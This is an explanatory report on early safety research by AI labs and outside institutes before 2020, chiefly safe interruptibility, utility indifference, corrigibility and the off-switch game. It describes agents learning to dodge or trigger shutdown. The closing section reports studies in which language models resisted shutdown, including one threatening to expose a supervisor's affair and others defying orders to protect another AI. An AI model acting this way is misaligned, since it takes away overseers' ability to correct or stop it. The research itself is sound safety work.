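# Early collaborations between AI labs and independent safety researchers before 2020

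## The labs, the outside institutes and the state of safety research in 2015

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. In 2015 few people worked on it full time, and most of them were at small institutes separate from the companies building the systems. Over the next few years, researchers at the institutes and the companies began to write safety papers together, as did researchers at rival companies. The best known of these papers are three from 2016 and 2017.

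An AI lab is a company or nonprofit that builds leading AI systems, and an independent safety researcher works for an employer that does not. The distinction is rough, since people and money often moved between the two sides, but it fits 2015 reasonably well.

### The labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying the company, and press reports put the price at $400 million to $500 million, according to AFP's story *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* relayed a report that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal. DeepMind's early reputation rested on games. Google DeepMind, as the company is now called, counts a program named DQN among its first breakthroughs. DQN learned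 49 Atari games from raw pixels and an instruction to maximise the score. AlphaGo, which the lab unveiled in 2015, became the first program to defeat a world champion at Go.

Google also had a research group called Google Brain, which worked on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Google owned both Google Brain and DeepMind, but they had separate staffs until it merged them in 2023. OpenAI was the last of these labs to be founded, in December 2015, as a nonprofit in San Francisco with Elon Musk among its founders and funders. It kept its nonprofit structure until 2019.

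### The institutes outside

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its staff spent the first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history by Anders Sandberg (2024), describes how the focus shifted to AI. Bostrom started a book on threats to humanity's survival in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the others, and the book became the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI also hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers, in 2011 and 2012. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024 after a long quarrel over hiring, paperwork and autonomy. The journalist Tom Ough describes both sides of the quarrel in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

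The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was older and more mathematical. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until after its 2012 conference, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *2015 in review*, its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon (2016), reported that MIRI had received $1,584,109 in contributions that year and doubled its research team from three people to six.

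One of MIRI's main topics was "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to check. Suppose a program will print a single number. A good reasoner who cannot run it should still not give "it prints 3" and "it prints 7" probabilities that add up to more than 1. After seeing enough digits of π, the same reasoner should also come to expect 8s and 3s equally often, even without a proof. In 2015, MIRI's researchers found a separate algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. This was serious mathematics, but it dealt with idealised reasoners and was far removed from the neural networks that were learning to play Atari games.

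MIRI did worse on error tolerance, the topic nearest to everyday engineering. This was its name for the problem of building an agent that lets its operators correct it when they have made a mistake in its design. Malo Bourgon rated the year's progress on the topic as "limited" and wondered whether the problem was less tractable than MIRI had thought. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that it would split its time between the old agenda and a new one focused on machine learning.

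The other two outside organisations were newer. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. In 2015 Russell still ran an ordinary university research group. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others started the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the Boston area in 2014. FLI did little research of its own, and its volunteers organised conferences and gave out grants.

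### Why each side needed the other

Google's reported price for DeepMind was several hundred times what FHI or MIRI spent in a year. The difference in skills mattered at least as much as the difference in money. Open Philanthropy, a group that advises large donors, concluded in its 2015 survey of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the problem received very little attention from dedicated researchers, and very little of that from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. Holden Karnofsky found much the same in a 2016 essay of the same title. He wrote that few people at the safety organisations had much experience of mainstream AI research, that some private labs had expressed "informal interest", and that the field's culture gave its leading researchers little incentive to go further.

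MIRI's own 2015 publication list, which is heavy on logic, decision theory and game theory, also suggests that AI safety was neglected, as Open Philanthropy had concluded. One might discount Open Philanthropy's verdict on its own because the organization looks for neglected causes.

The institutes also lacked standing. Sandberg recalls that some AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and says FHI's staff began publishing at AI conferences partly in response. Having a co-author from a famous lab also helped the institutes gain standing. In a review of research it had funded, published in its *2016 Annual Report*, FLI credited DeepMind's co-authorship of the interruptibility paper, and the press coverage that followed, with helping to bring concerns about control into the mainstream.

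The benefits to the labs are harder to document. They had the engineers, computers and agents needed to test ideas, but few staff whose job was safety. Business Insider India still treated such appointments as news in November 2016, in *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines*. Outsiders could offer years of thought about how a capable agent might go wrong. But the labs could also hire those outsiders, and before long they did, which suggests that the labs needed collaboration less than the outsiders did.

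People at the labs and the outside institutes already knew each other, but they had not yet produced much research together. Hassabis had spoken at an FHI conference in January 2011, when DeepMind was new, and Bourgon wrote that MIRI had built closer relationships in 2015 with people at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI.

### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the grants

FLI brought the two groups together at its conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 with roughly 80 participants. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme, which covered economics, law and ethics, the route to human-level AI, and whether an "intelligence explosion" (AI improving itself faster and faster) was science or fiction. DeepMind's three founders sat on the organising committee, and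 Legg shared a panel with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat anyone's remarks without permission, so there is little record of what people said to each other. The caption of the group photograph, however, names five people who would appear as authors on the three joint papers within two and a half years: Laurent Orseau, Stuart Armstrong, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Legg.

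An open letter followed within days. By 11 January more than 70 researchers had signed it, including all three DeepMind founders and a half-dozen other Google staff, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), FHI's sibling institute at Cambridge. The text, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summarized the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

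The detail was in an attached list of research topics, of which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the full version. They sort the technical work by the way a system can fail:

- Verification: how to prove that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity: how to make sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway.
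- Security: how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control: how to keep meaningful human control once the system is running. Their gloss is "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Most of the later joint papers fall under the headings of validity and control. Russell and colleagues named problems and pointed to existing literature, but an engineer at a lab could have signed the letter without knowing what experiment to run next.

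The letter eventually drew more than 8,000 signatures. Open Philanthropy, which sent people to the conference and had good reason to welcome the result, was unsure how far the signatories thought they were endorsing research on losing control of advanced AI, rather than the less contentious topics on the list. The text was easy to agree with because it also covered unemployment, self-driving cars and software bugs. Still, it made the subject respectable and influenced at least one donor.

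On 15 January 2015, Musk pledged $10 million for research, most of it technical, which FLI would administer (CSER, 2015). FLI invited proposals for about $6 million, and nearly 300 teams applied, requesting close to $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and added $1,186,000. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that on 1 July FLI named 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million over up to three years, and kept $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas looked most promising later.

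FHI and CSER together received £1 million. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the money would make FHI the largest research institute in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human machines, a sign of how small the field was. MIRI got $250,000 over three years for its mathematical agenda. Other awards went to university groups, including several studying how a machine could learn what people value.

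Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, the technique behind DeepMind's results, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected that this was partly because FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and because some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. The first large round of safety funding therefore supported research on the systems that labs were building less than it supported other approaches.

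### Reinforcement learning, with one robot

The joint papers rely on reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent is trained by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Russell and colleagues illustrate a badly chosen goal with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell's textbook, and this report will use the same robot to explain all the vocabulary.

The agent is the program that makes the robot's decisions. The environment is everything the program acts on, including the room, the dirt, and the robot's own wheels and dust container. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment (where the robot is, where the dirt is), chooses an action, such as driving forward or switching on the suction, and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the formula that produces this number. Here it gives 1 for each unit of dirt the robot picks up and 0 otherwise.

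A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, given the state. Training is a search for a better policy. The agent tries actions, some at random, and shifts toward those that have brought more reward over time.

"Over time" needs a definition, because reward now and reward in an hour have to go into a single sum. The usual device is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward a little more. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total that the agent tries to make large is

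r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is near 0, the agent gives almost no weight to rewards beyond the next step, and as γ approaches 1, it weighs later rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows that policy. Many learning methods instead estimate the value of taking each action in a state, then pick the action with the highest estimate.

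In a simple example, the floor has ten units of dirt and the robot can pick up one per step. Policy A cleans the floor and stops. Policy B cleans the floor, spends one step dumping the dirt back out, and repeats this forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, policy A has a value of about 6.5 at the start and policy B about 9.5. With γ = 0.99, the values are about 9.6 and 91. Policy B is better in both cases, and its margin grows as the agent gives more weight to future rewards. The agent has learned correctly, but the designer wanted a clean floor and rewarded collecting dirt. Russell and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward on how clean the floor is, though this kind of fix is easier to specify for a vacuum cleaner than for many other tasks.

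Karnofsky carried the same logic further. DeepMind's Atari player took the game score as its reward and could only press the controls, so it had to play well to get a high score. A more capable agent with more freedom of action might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and that it should avoid being switched off while it did so. This would be a formally correct solution to the reinforcement learning problem. Karnofsky thought such risks did not apply to the systems of 2016, but the worry gave theorists of advanced AI and builders of game-playing agents a problem they could state in the same notation.

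### The three joint papers

- June 2016: in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI asked when people can interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruption.
- June 2016: in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine learning systems.
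- June 2017: in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on a reward that a neural network had learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips.

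## Safe interruptibility: the definition, the proofs and their limits

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, is the earliest of the three joint papers. It deals with a side effect of stopping a machine while it is still learning, and introduces the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry a box in for a reward of 1, which is higher because the boxes outside matter more to its owners. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing for the trip. If we ignore the walk out, which earns nothing, the shutdowns reduce the average reward for fetching a box from 1 to 0.5. Sorting earns 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

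The owners set sensible rewards, and the person was right to step in. But the learning algorithm can't distinguish an operator's intervention from any other feature of the job, so it adapts to the operator as it would to a slippery floor. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the rainy trips from the training data is likely to bias the learning too, because a robot that trains only on dry trips learns that it never rains.

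### Utility indifference and corrigibility

Armstrong had been working on a more dramatic version of this problem for six years. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. A very capable AI could get round this by first taking control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for it, so that it would gain nothing from taking control.

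Let X be a chance event that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1 and leaves them alone if it comes out as 0. Take all the possible futures that share the same history up to X, and let U₁ and U₀ be the AI's average utility in the futures where X is 1 and where X is 0. Armstrong leaves the utility u of each X = 0 future as it is, and replaces the utility of each X = 1 future with

v = u − U₁ + U₀

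The average of v over the futures with an explosion is then U₁ − U₁ + U₀, which is U₀. For example, if the AI expects a utility of 100 from carrying on and 0 from destruction, the correction adds 100 to every future in which it blows up. Armstrong proves that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of an explosion, so it has no reason to spend effort on the detonator.

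Armstrong acknowledged that if the AI can work out in advance how X will turn out, the correction may involve dividing zero by zero, so a quantum measurement would be a safer trigger than a coin toss. He also noted that people probably could not sort the possible futures into the right groups, and that handing that job to the AI would be risky. An AI that rewrites itself might keep the correction but defeat its purpose in another way.

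In January 2015, three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, Armstrong and three MIRI researchers took the idea to a workshop in Austin, Texas. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must also not deceive them, should repair or at least report broken safety measures, and must ensure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) applies indifference to the related problem of agents that learn their values from people and so have a motive to manipulate the learning process.

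Soares and colleagues studied a toy case with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It has one utility function, U_N, for normal work and another, U_S, for shutting down. If shutting down pays too little, the agent will go to some trouble to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If it pays too much, the agent will try to bring the press about, possibly by doing harm on purpose so that alarmed programmers reach for the button. Indifference removes both incentives by adding a correction to U_S whenever the programmers press. For a first action a₁, the correction is

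f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

where E stands for the average the agent expects. The agent now shuts down on command and will not pay any price, however small, to change the chance of a press. Unfortunately, it will not pay any price to keep the button working either. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not take the slightest trouble to make the machinery obey the shutdown button, because the correction compensates it in advance for whatever goes wrong during a shutdown.

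In the second failure, the agent arranges for its own shutdown button to be pressed. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Heads is then the only outcome without a press, and since the correction credits the agent with what it would expect in that case, its expected utility rises to 10, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", and they concluded that even their simplified version of the problem remained unsolved.

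Orseau and Armstrong took on a more modest problem. When MIRI (2016) announced their paper, it explained that utility indifference was about programmers changing an agent's goals, while interruptibility is about programmers overriding its everyday behaviour. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky classes the problem as a part of corrigibility as machine learning researchers would see it. The narrower question suited a collaboration with DeepMind well because researchers could ask it about algorithms that people were already using.

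### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong first change where the interruption takes place. In the warehouse story, the shutdown is part of the environment's response to the robot's attempt to fetch a box. They instead let the operator's signal temporarily take over the robot's controls, so that the interruption looks like the robot's own choice of action in its record. The zero reward then counts against "drive back inside" rather than "fetch a box". They say this solves half of the problem.

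An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I takes the history so far, h, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. It might return 1 when the operator's remote signal arrives, or when a sensor detects the edge of a cliff.
- The bound θₜ (theta), also between 0 and 1, caps the probability of an interruption at time step t.
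- The interruption policy π_INT is what the agent does during an interruption, such as standing still or backing away from the cliff.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, which the paper calls the base policy, the probability that the agent takes action a after history h is

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + [1 − θₜ·I(h)]·π(a | h)

INT(π) is the interruptible policy. If the operator has pressed the button, so that I(h) = 1, and θₜ is 0.9, the robot follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its usual policy π with probability 0.1. θₜ is part of the agent's design. It is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that somebody presses it.

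The proofs require the button to fail sometimes, for instance one time in ten. If the robot drove home every time it rained, it would never find out what fetching a box in the rain is worth, so it might never learn the best policy for a world without interruptions. The probability that the button works, θ, therefore has to stay below 1. It also has to rise towards 1, because people want a reliable button.

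Orseau and Armstrong show that both can happen together if the agent explores and disobeys at rates that fall slowly enough. In one of their schedules, on the nth visit to a state, the agent picks a random action with probability c/√n and θ is 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance that the agent picks a random action and also escapes interruption is then at least cc′/n. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent will try every action in every state infinitely often. With c′ = 1, the robot has a 90% chance of obeying on its hundredth visit to a state and a 99% chance on its ten-thousandth. Their other schedule uses the logarithm of elapsed time and is slower still. With the same constant, the robot would ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps.

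So the button is least reliable early in training, when an unskilled agent is most likely to need stopping. An engineer could add a separate power switch that always works, but the proofs do not cover what an agent would learn from being switched off that way.

### What "safe" means

After any number of interruptions, a safely interruptible agent should be learning to act as well as possible in a world where nobody will ever interrupt it again. To make this exact, let the agent live with its interruptions up to time t and call the resulting history hₜ. Now imagine that the interruptions stop for good. Compare the value of continuing from hₜ with π*, the best policy for a world without interruptions, and the value of continuing from the same point with the agent's own base policy π. The policy π is asymptotically safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption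 policy π_INT, there is a sequence θₜ that tends to 1 and for which

V(π* | hₜ) − V(π | hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

This is the strong version. The weak version requires only that the average gap over the first t steps shrink to zero, so the agent can still lapse as long as lapses become rare. An interruption can leave the agent somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and some mistakes are permanent, so both policies start from the same history. Otherwise, the definition could unfairly compare a robot already at the bottom of the cliff with one that never went near it.

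A two-state example from the paper shows how an agent can fail. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The agent starts in the first state, where action b earns 0.9 and keeps it there, and action a earns 1 and takes it to the second state. In the second state a earns 1 again, but the operator interrupts the agent there, forcing it to take b, which earns 0.

Without interruptions the agent should always choose a. It then earns 1 at every step, for a value of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. With θ at 0.5 or more, the second step brings in at most 0.5 on average. Even if every later step earned the full 1, the same policy would be worth no more than

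1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

The agent can instead choose b in the first state forever, which earns 0.9 a step and has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It never enters the second state, so the operator never interrupts it, just as with the warehouse robot that stays indoors. The gap between 2 and 1.8 does not close with time, so the agent fails even the weak version of the definition.

An agent that dodges interruptions is doing what reinforcement learning normally aims for, since dodging earns the most reward when the operator will interrupt. To be safely interruptible, an agent has to learn the policy that would be best without interruptions, and keep following it even though they occur.

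### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

The textbook algorithms Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the value of taking each action a in each state s. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, each algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a new target. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far.

Q-learning uses the update rule Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′.

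Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the action the agent really takes next.

Only the last term differs. Q-learning uses the value of the best action the agent could take next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action it actually took next. Researchers call Sarsa "on-policy" and Q-learning "off-policy", because Q-learning can learn about the best policy while following another one.

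The two-state example shows how Q-learning and Sarsa treat interruptions differently. Suppose the table already holds the correct values for a world without interruptions, so in the second state a is worth 2 and b is worth 1 (nothing now, then half of 2). The agent takes a in the first state, earns 1 and moves to the second state, where the operator interrupts and forces b. Q-learning ignores the forced action, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa uses the forced action, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the operator interrupts half the time, Sarsa's targets average 1.75. Dodging is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to dodge.

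The general proof for Q-learning is short because it relies mostly on a convergence result proved decades earlier. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the Q-table converges to the true optimal values no matter which policy produced the experience. Interruptions change how often each entry is updated, but not the value it converges to. As random exploration decreases to zero, the base policy picks the highest-valued action in the table, which is optimal when the table is correct. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. It also assumes bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace.

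Sarsa also converges, but to the values of the interrupted policy, and Orseau and Armstrong use the two-state example to prove that it is not safely interruptible. They fix this with one change to the update, replacing the action the agent actually takes next with one sampled from its base policy, the policy it would follow without interruptions. They call the result Safe-Sarsa. The bound θ no longer appears in the target, and the table converges to the same values as it would without interruptions.

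Q-learning is immune to interruptions only if they are routed through the robot's own controls. If a person picks up the robot on its way to a box, the zero reward goes into the entry for fetching boxes, and Q-learning learns to stay indoors, as Sarsa does.

### An ideal agent

Tabular Q-learning only works in small, well-behaved environments. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to know whether a far more capable agent could be safely interruptible, partly because Bostrom and others had argued that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown to protect its expected reward.

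Orseau and Armstrong used an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had described in 2011. It is a relative of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans optimally across all of them. AIXI, which no computer could run, was the obvious candidate, but it explores too little to guarantee that it learns the best behaviour in the long run. The 2011 agent has a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments. It acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen so far, and occasionally acts at random for a stretch of time.

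They changed it in two small ways. The agent starts its random stretches more often, with a probability that falls roughly as 1/√t instead of 1/t, and it sticks to one plan between stretches. The first change lets θ rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With the original exploration rate, θ would have had to follow 1 − 1/log(log t), which they found "unsatisfyingly slow".

They then prove that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense in every deterministic computable environment. If the agent has settled on a wrong model of the world, and the mistake keeps reducing its reward by more than some fixed amount, then some sequence of actions of limited length would expose the mistake. The agent's random stretches grow longer and longer, so infinitely many of them are long enough. Infinitely many of those will also escape interruption and happen to contain that sequence, so the agent eventually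 rules out the wrong model.

Orseau and Armstrong present this as a counterexample to the worry about superintelligence, and it refutes the claim that every sufficiently capable agent must resist interruption. It is much weaker evidence about the agents people are likely to build. Their agent does not resist interruption, because it always plans as if nobody will interrupt it, and a designer has to build it that way.

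### What the proofs leave out

All of these results concern the limit of infinite time. They do not establish how biased an agent will be after a day or a year of training, and a robot could avoid the rain for as long as it is in use without contradicting any of them.

The need for endless exploration is a more serious problem. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and it assumes that the agent can always get back to where it was. But operators interrupt a robot at the edge of a cliff to stop it from ever driving over. These conditions are acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse full of people, and they fit worst in the cases where people most want a stop button.

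Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, and ask how to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns from it. For the vacuum cleaner that earns reward by dumping dirt and collecting it again, safe interruptibility guarantees only that the robot will resume this behavior when its owner releases the button.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* states that it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safely interruptible. It also sets aside scheduled interruptions. If a robot shuts down every night at 2 a.m., its owners would like it to put down whatever it is carrying at 1:59, but an agent that behaves as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to. Such an agent also has no reason to repair a broken button, which Soares and colleagues had wanted a corrigible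 agent to do. Even so, the problem was concrete enough for DeepMind to include it in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, its 2017 set of test environments.

### The off-switch game

A few months later, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) at Berkeley took the opposite approach in *The Off-Switch Game*, asking when an agent that fully understands its off switch would choose not to disable it. One of the four, Pieter Abbeel, was also at OpenAI, so this too was partly a joint paper.

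The robot in the game aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, U, could be positive or negative. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive.

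Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to U = 10 and a 40% chance to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting for a rational human is worth 6, because the human allows the action only if U = 10. The robot therefore has a positive incentive to keep its off switch, since it loses nothing by waiting and learns about U from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the human is rational and the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative.

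The argument is weaker, though, if the human can make mistakes. In this example, if the human makes the right call with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which beats acting at once only if q is above 0.6. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, the human has to be right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach. They also found that a robot that is more uncertain than it should be waits more readily but does less good, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

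Later work has mostly confirmed how much depends on the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model because the robot cannot always count on a rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that, with a human of limited rationality, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, although this uncertainty alone is not enough.

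Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper objection before the off-switch game was proposed. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but left uncertain about what produces it, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty about the facts does not extend to the mistaken recipe its programmers gave it for interpreting them. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot maximises the human's own utility and interprets the human's choices correctly. These are strong assumptions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

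Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors described "The Off-Switch Game" as complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's paper, which seems right. In the game, the robot's best policy is to let the human turn it off. Orseau and Armstrong show when turning an agent off does not stop it from learning the best policy. The game requires an agent that reasons about people, while Orseau and Armstrong's approach works with an agent that has no concept of a person, which made it much easier to apply in 2016.

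### Several agents at once

In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and two colleagues at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, found that the guarantee does not carry over to groups of agents. In their example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, despite a small penalty, because Adam then never brakes. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't. Bob's car has learned to prevent interruptions even though nobody interrupted it. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not help.

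The original definition is also hard to apply to groups, since the best policy for one agent depends on what all the others are doing. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced it with two conditions. First, the agents must keep exploring indefinitely while θ rises to 1. Second, at every step, given the current Q-tables, the state and the action taken, the probability of each possible update must not depend on θ.

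Q-learning agents meet both conditions if they can see every agent's actions, but not if they see only their own. The proof of the negative result uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. When the first agent plays 0, the two match only if the second agent is not interrupted and happens to explore. As θ rises, the first agent learns that 0 rarely earns a reward, and it cannot tell why because it does not see the second agent's actions.

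The remedy is to signal every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, and to discard those steps before learning. Orseau and Armstrong had warned against this kind of deletion, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it is harmless in their model. The chance of an interruption in that model depends on the situation and the action but not on what happens next, so deleting the interrupted steps does not distort what the agents learn about how the world responds. Deleting steps because of their outcome, such as every trip that ended in rain, would distort it. They left open what happens when a neural network replaces the table. A network generalises from one state to another, so it might overfit to the states that interruptions tend to push the agent into. DeepMind's Atari player already used a network, so the theory was still some way behind practice in 2017.

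### The "big red button" in the press

Most newspaper readers would have come across a rather different account of the paper. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* described an attempt to stop AI from ruling over the human race. TechRadar's *Don't panic* joked about a kill switch for "whatever robot army is currently marching on the major capitals of the world". Newsweek wrote of an off switch and an "out-of-control rogue agent", and the World Economic Forum ran Myers's (2016) *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*. Business Insider was more accurate, explaining that the aim was to make sure agents don't learn to prevent people from taking control, though it credited the paper to Orseau, Armstrong "and several others" when Orseau and Armstrong were the only authors.

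The "big red button" in the press coverage was already in Orseau and Armstrong's abstract, which mentions that an agent might learn to disable it. But they did not build a button, and their proofs assume that a working one exists. El Mhamdi and colleagues called the coverage misleading for this reason. They argued that installing a kill switch is not technically challenging, and that the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. The University of Oxford's own account, Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, kept to the research on repeated interruptions, although its title somewhat overstated the significance of a theorem about Q-tables.

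### Language models and shutdown

By 2025 researchers could test whether real AI systems resist shutdown, and some do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the evidence sceptically. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 was given access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair. In a larger study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models usually found a way to keep working. An explicit instruction to accept shutdown nearly eliminated this behaviour in two of them but not in the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated it completely in the three models they tried.

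Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence for catastrophe. The maths study used a single task with nothing serious at stake, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. That assessment is fair but limited, because clear instructions help only when someone has foreseen the conflict and written them.

In a study from April 2026, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested seven models in scenarios where following an order would shut down another AI. According to Toback, in *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That*, models defied direct instructions to protect the other system. The researchers said in Fortune (2026) that the models might be reproducing human patterns of loyalty, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. The models in all these tests are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

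Thorstad lists Orseau and Armstrong's paper among the formal results used to argue that shutdown is not so hard to achieve. The paper offers little support for that argument when applied to language models. Its theorems concern an agent that people interrupt repeatedly while it learns, and the bias those interruptions leave behind. In the maths test, a model that had already finished training received a shutdown warning mid-task and had to weigh one instruction against another. A model could resist in that situation even if nobody had ever interrupted its training. Language models also don't meet the theorems' technical conditions. They are neural networks rather than tables, they cannot explore every possible conversation infinitely often, and developers usually apply reinforcement learning to them with policy-gradient methods, which belong to the policy-search family that Orseau and Armstrong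 left open.

Thorstad describes later work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that follows more closely from the older idea of indifference. They trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between shorter and longer episodes, so that the agents would gain nothing by delaying a shutdown. The training worked, but the agents divided their choices between short and long episodes even when a longer one would have let them collect far more coins. Thorstad points out that this loss can be made arbitrarily large.

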